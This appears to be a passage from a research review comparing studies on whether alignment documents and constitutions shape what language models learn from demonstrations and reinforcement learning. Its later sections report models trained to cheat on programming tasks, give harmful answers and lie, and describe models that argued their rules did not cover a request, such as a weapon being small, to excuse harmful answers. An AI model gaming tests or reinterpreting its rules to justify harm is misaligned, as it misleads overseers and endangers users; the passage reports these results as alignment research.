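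Language models usually go through reinforcement learning as well as supervised training. Baines and colleagues repeated the ambiguous dispatch task on Gemma 4 26B with rewards in place of demonstrations, so the model had to find the crew that fit both motives. When it answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised charter choices by only 8 percentage points over the control. They report a 34-point gain after supervised training, but their full results give 40% and 20% for the two supervised models, a gap of 20 points, so the difference between the two training methods may be smaller than reported.

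Letting the model reason in writing helped somewhat, even before it received any rewards, but training on the task then slightly reduced this benefit. In its reasoning, the model often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, and sometimes quoted phrases it could only have seen in the documents, but then picked the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers don't know whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

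OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a similar fading in a model comparable to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One copy trained on about 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AIs behave well and explain why they didn't behave badly. Another trained on scenarios in which AIs behave badly, and a third trained on neither. All three then learned to reason through maths, coding and similar problems.

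On multiple-choice questions close to the fictional scenarios, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were small. In more realistic conversations, the copy that had read about good AIs and the copy that had read about bad AIs mostly behaved alike. Both did at least as well as the copy that had read about neither, and the copy that had read about bad AIs did best on a test of concern for human well-being. On tasks in which the model acted on its own, average scores did not differ significantly.

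OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by drawing attention to the subject, regardless of how the fictional AIs behaved. The company also cautions that it tried only one type of document and that 340 million tokens may have been too few. A more basic difference from the dispatch study is that the later training left out safety entirely, so it contained no demonstrations of good conduct for the documents to explain. The experiment therefore tests whether the effects of documents last, but not whether documents can settle an ambiguity in demonstrations.

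### Interpreting demonstrations or replacing them

Documents could change a model's behaviour without affecting what it learns from demonstrations. Baines and colleagues raise this possibility about Model Spec midtraining, which Chloe Li and colleagues introduced in May 2026. The method trains a model first on documents about its specification, which sets out how it should behave, and then on demonstrations.

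In the version that Baines and colleagues reproduced, the demonstrations express a liking for cream cheese. One set of documents connects this liking with affordability, and another connects it with America. If the documents determine how a model generalises from the demonstrations, the same cream cheese examples should increase one model's preference for affordable things and another's preference for American things. But training on documents about America might make a model more pro-American even without the demonstrations.

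To separate these effects, they calculate

(both − demonstrations only) − (documents only − neither)

where each term is a model's score for the trait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model favours American options 30% of the time with no extra training, 45% after the documents and 35% after the demonstrations. If it reaches 50% after both, the result is (50 − 35) − (45 − 30) = 0, so the documents had the same effect with or without the demonstrations. If it reaches 65%, the result is 15 points, and the documents have changed what the demonstrations taught.

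Baines and colleagues tested both sets of documents on six models. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were not significantly different from zero. Mistral Nemo had the largest effect for affordability but no significant effect for America, while Llama had the largest for America and none for affordability. So documents sometimes changed how a model interpreted the demonstrations, but not reliably.

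The same calculation applies to GLM-4.5-Air's dispatch choices, counting only answers that followed one of the two motives. Before the ambiguous dispatch demonstrations, the model trained on charter documents and the control each followed the charter in 70% of these answers. After the demonstrations, the model trained on charter documents followed it in 93% and the control in 40%. The charter documents therefore had no effect on their own but made a difference of about 52 points when combined with the demonstrations.

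The profit documents, by contrast, raised the share of profit choices by about 31 points before the demonstrations and 35 after, so nearly all of their effect was independent of the demonstrations. Both estimates are rough, because more than half of the control model's answers were unreadable before it had learned the task. Still, compared with most of the cream cheese results, the charter result is better evidence that documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous demonstrations.

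Baines and colleagues also reproduced an experiment on whether Model Spec midtraining withstands contrary demonstrations. The tests measured drastic misbehaviour and were similar to those in *Teaching Claude Why*. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 initially misbehaved in 67% of cases. The rate was 44% after good demonstrations alone and 6% after both documents and good demonstrations. When 2% of the demonstrations showed the opposite conduct, the rate rose to 65% without documents and 31% with them. When 20% did, the rate with documents returned to 67%.

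The documents gave more protection here than in the dispatch task, perhaps because the remaining demonstrations were unambiguous and showed good conduct together with the reasoning behind it. The original study had reported a more gradual loss of protection, but Baines and colleagues found that its starting values conflicted with another result in the same study. The released models and the team's own retraining both agreed with that other result.

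### The same rules with different reasons

In all of these experiments, the model with documents and the control differ in both the rules and the reasons they have read about. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) kept the rules nearly constant and changed the reasons. They wrote three constitutions for gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Each contained the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America.

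The first constitution gave no reasons. The second said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from American interests. For example, it said the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. Each model trained on documents about its constitution, then on demonstrations, and then by reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded following the rules. When asked to explain a choice, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America, so both had learned to state the reason their constitutions gave.

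Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for breaking their rules, either by answering harmful requests or by cheating on programming tasks. The constitutions slowed the training on harmful requests but didn't stop it. Halfway through, the models with constitutions gave harmful answers to 60% of the relevant test requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By the end, the rates were about equal. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm learned just as slowly, so neither that rule nor the reason for it can have caused the delay.

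The choice of constitution made little difference to how the models behaved. The three groups had overlapping rates of harmful answers, and the two that also trained on programming tasks cheated about equally often. No set of reasons consistently led to better results in later honesty tests or in tests of other misbehaviour.

The constitutions changed how the models justified harmful answers. Before 92% of their harmful answers, models with constitutions reasoned that their rules didn't cover the request, for example because a weapon was small. The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification. Models given only rules made such arguments about as often as models also given the reasons for them, so knowing the rules seems to have been enough to produce the arguments. The models still knew their rules and used them to argue for what the rewards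 had taught them to do.

Some effects of the earlier training persisted in behaviour that the rewards did not target. After learning to cheat on programming tasks, the models with constitutions still cheated about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks. After the training on harmful requests, they lied only slightly more than before, while the original model's lying increased.

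According to Khursheed and colleagues, Li and colleagues found that explaining the values behind rules made models *less* likely to reinterpret those rules to excuse breaking them. That comparison involved no later rewards for breaking the rules, so both findings can be right. Khursheed and colleagues also tested only one model, with one round of training per constitution, which makes small differences between the reasons hard to detect.

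Their tests were also limited as a comparison of reasons because all three constitutions forbade the same harmful answers. A model that had fully absorbed its reason would have refused just as one given only the rules would. The reasons would lead to different actions only in unusual cases, such as a harmful act that benefited America without damaging trust in American AI. The dispatch study included cases where the motives conflicted, but its documents changed the rules along with the motives.
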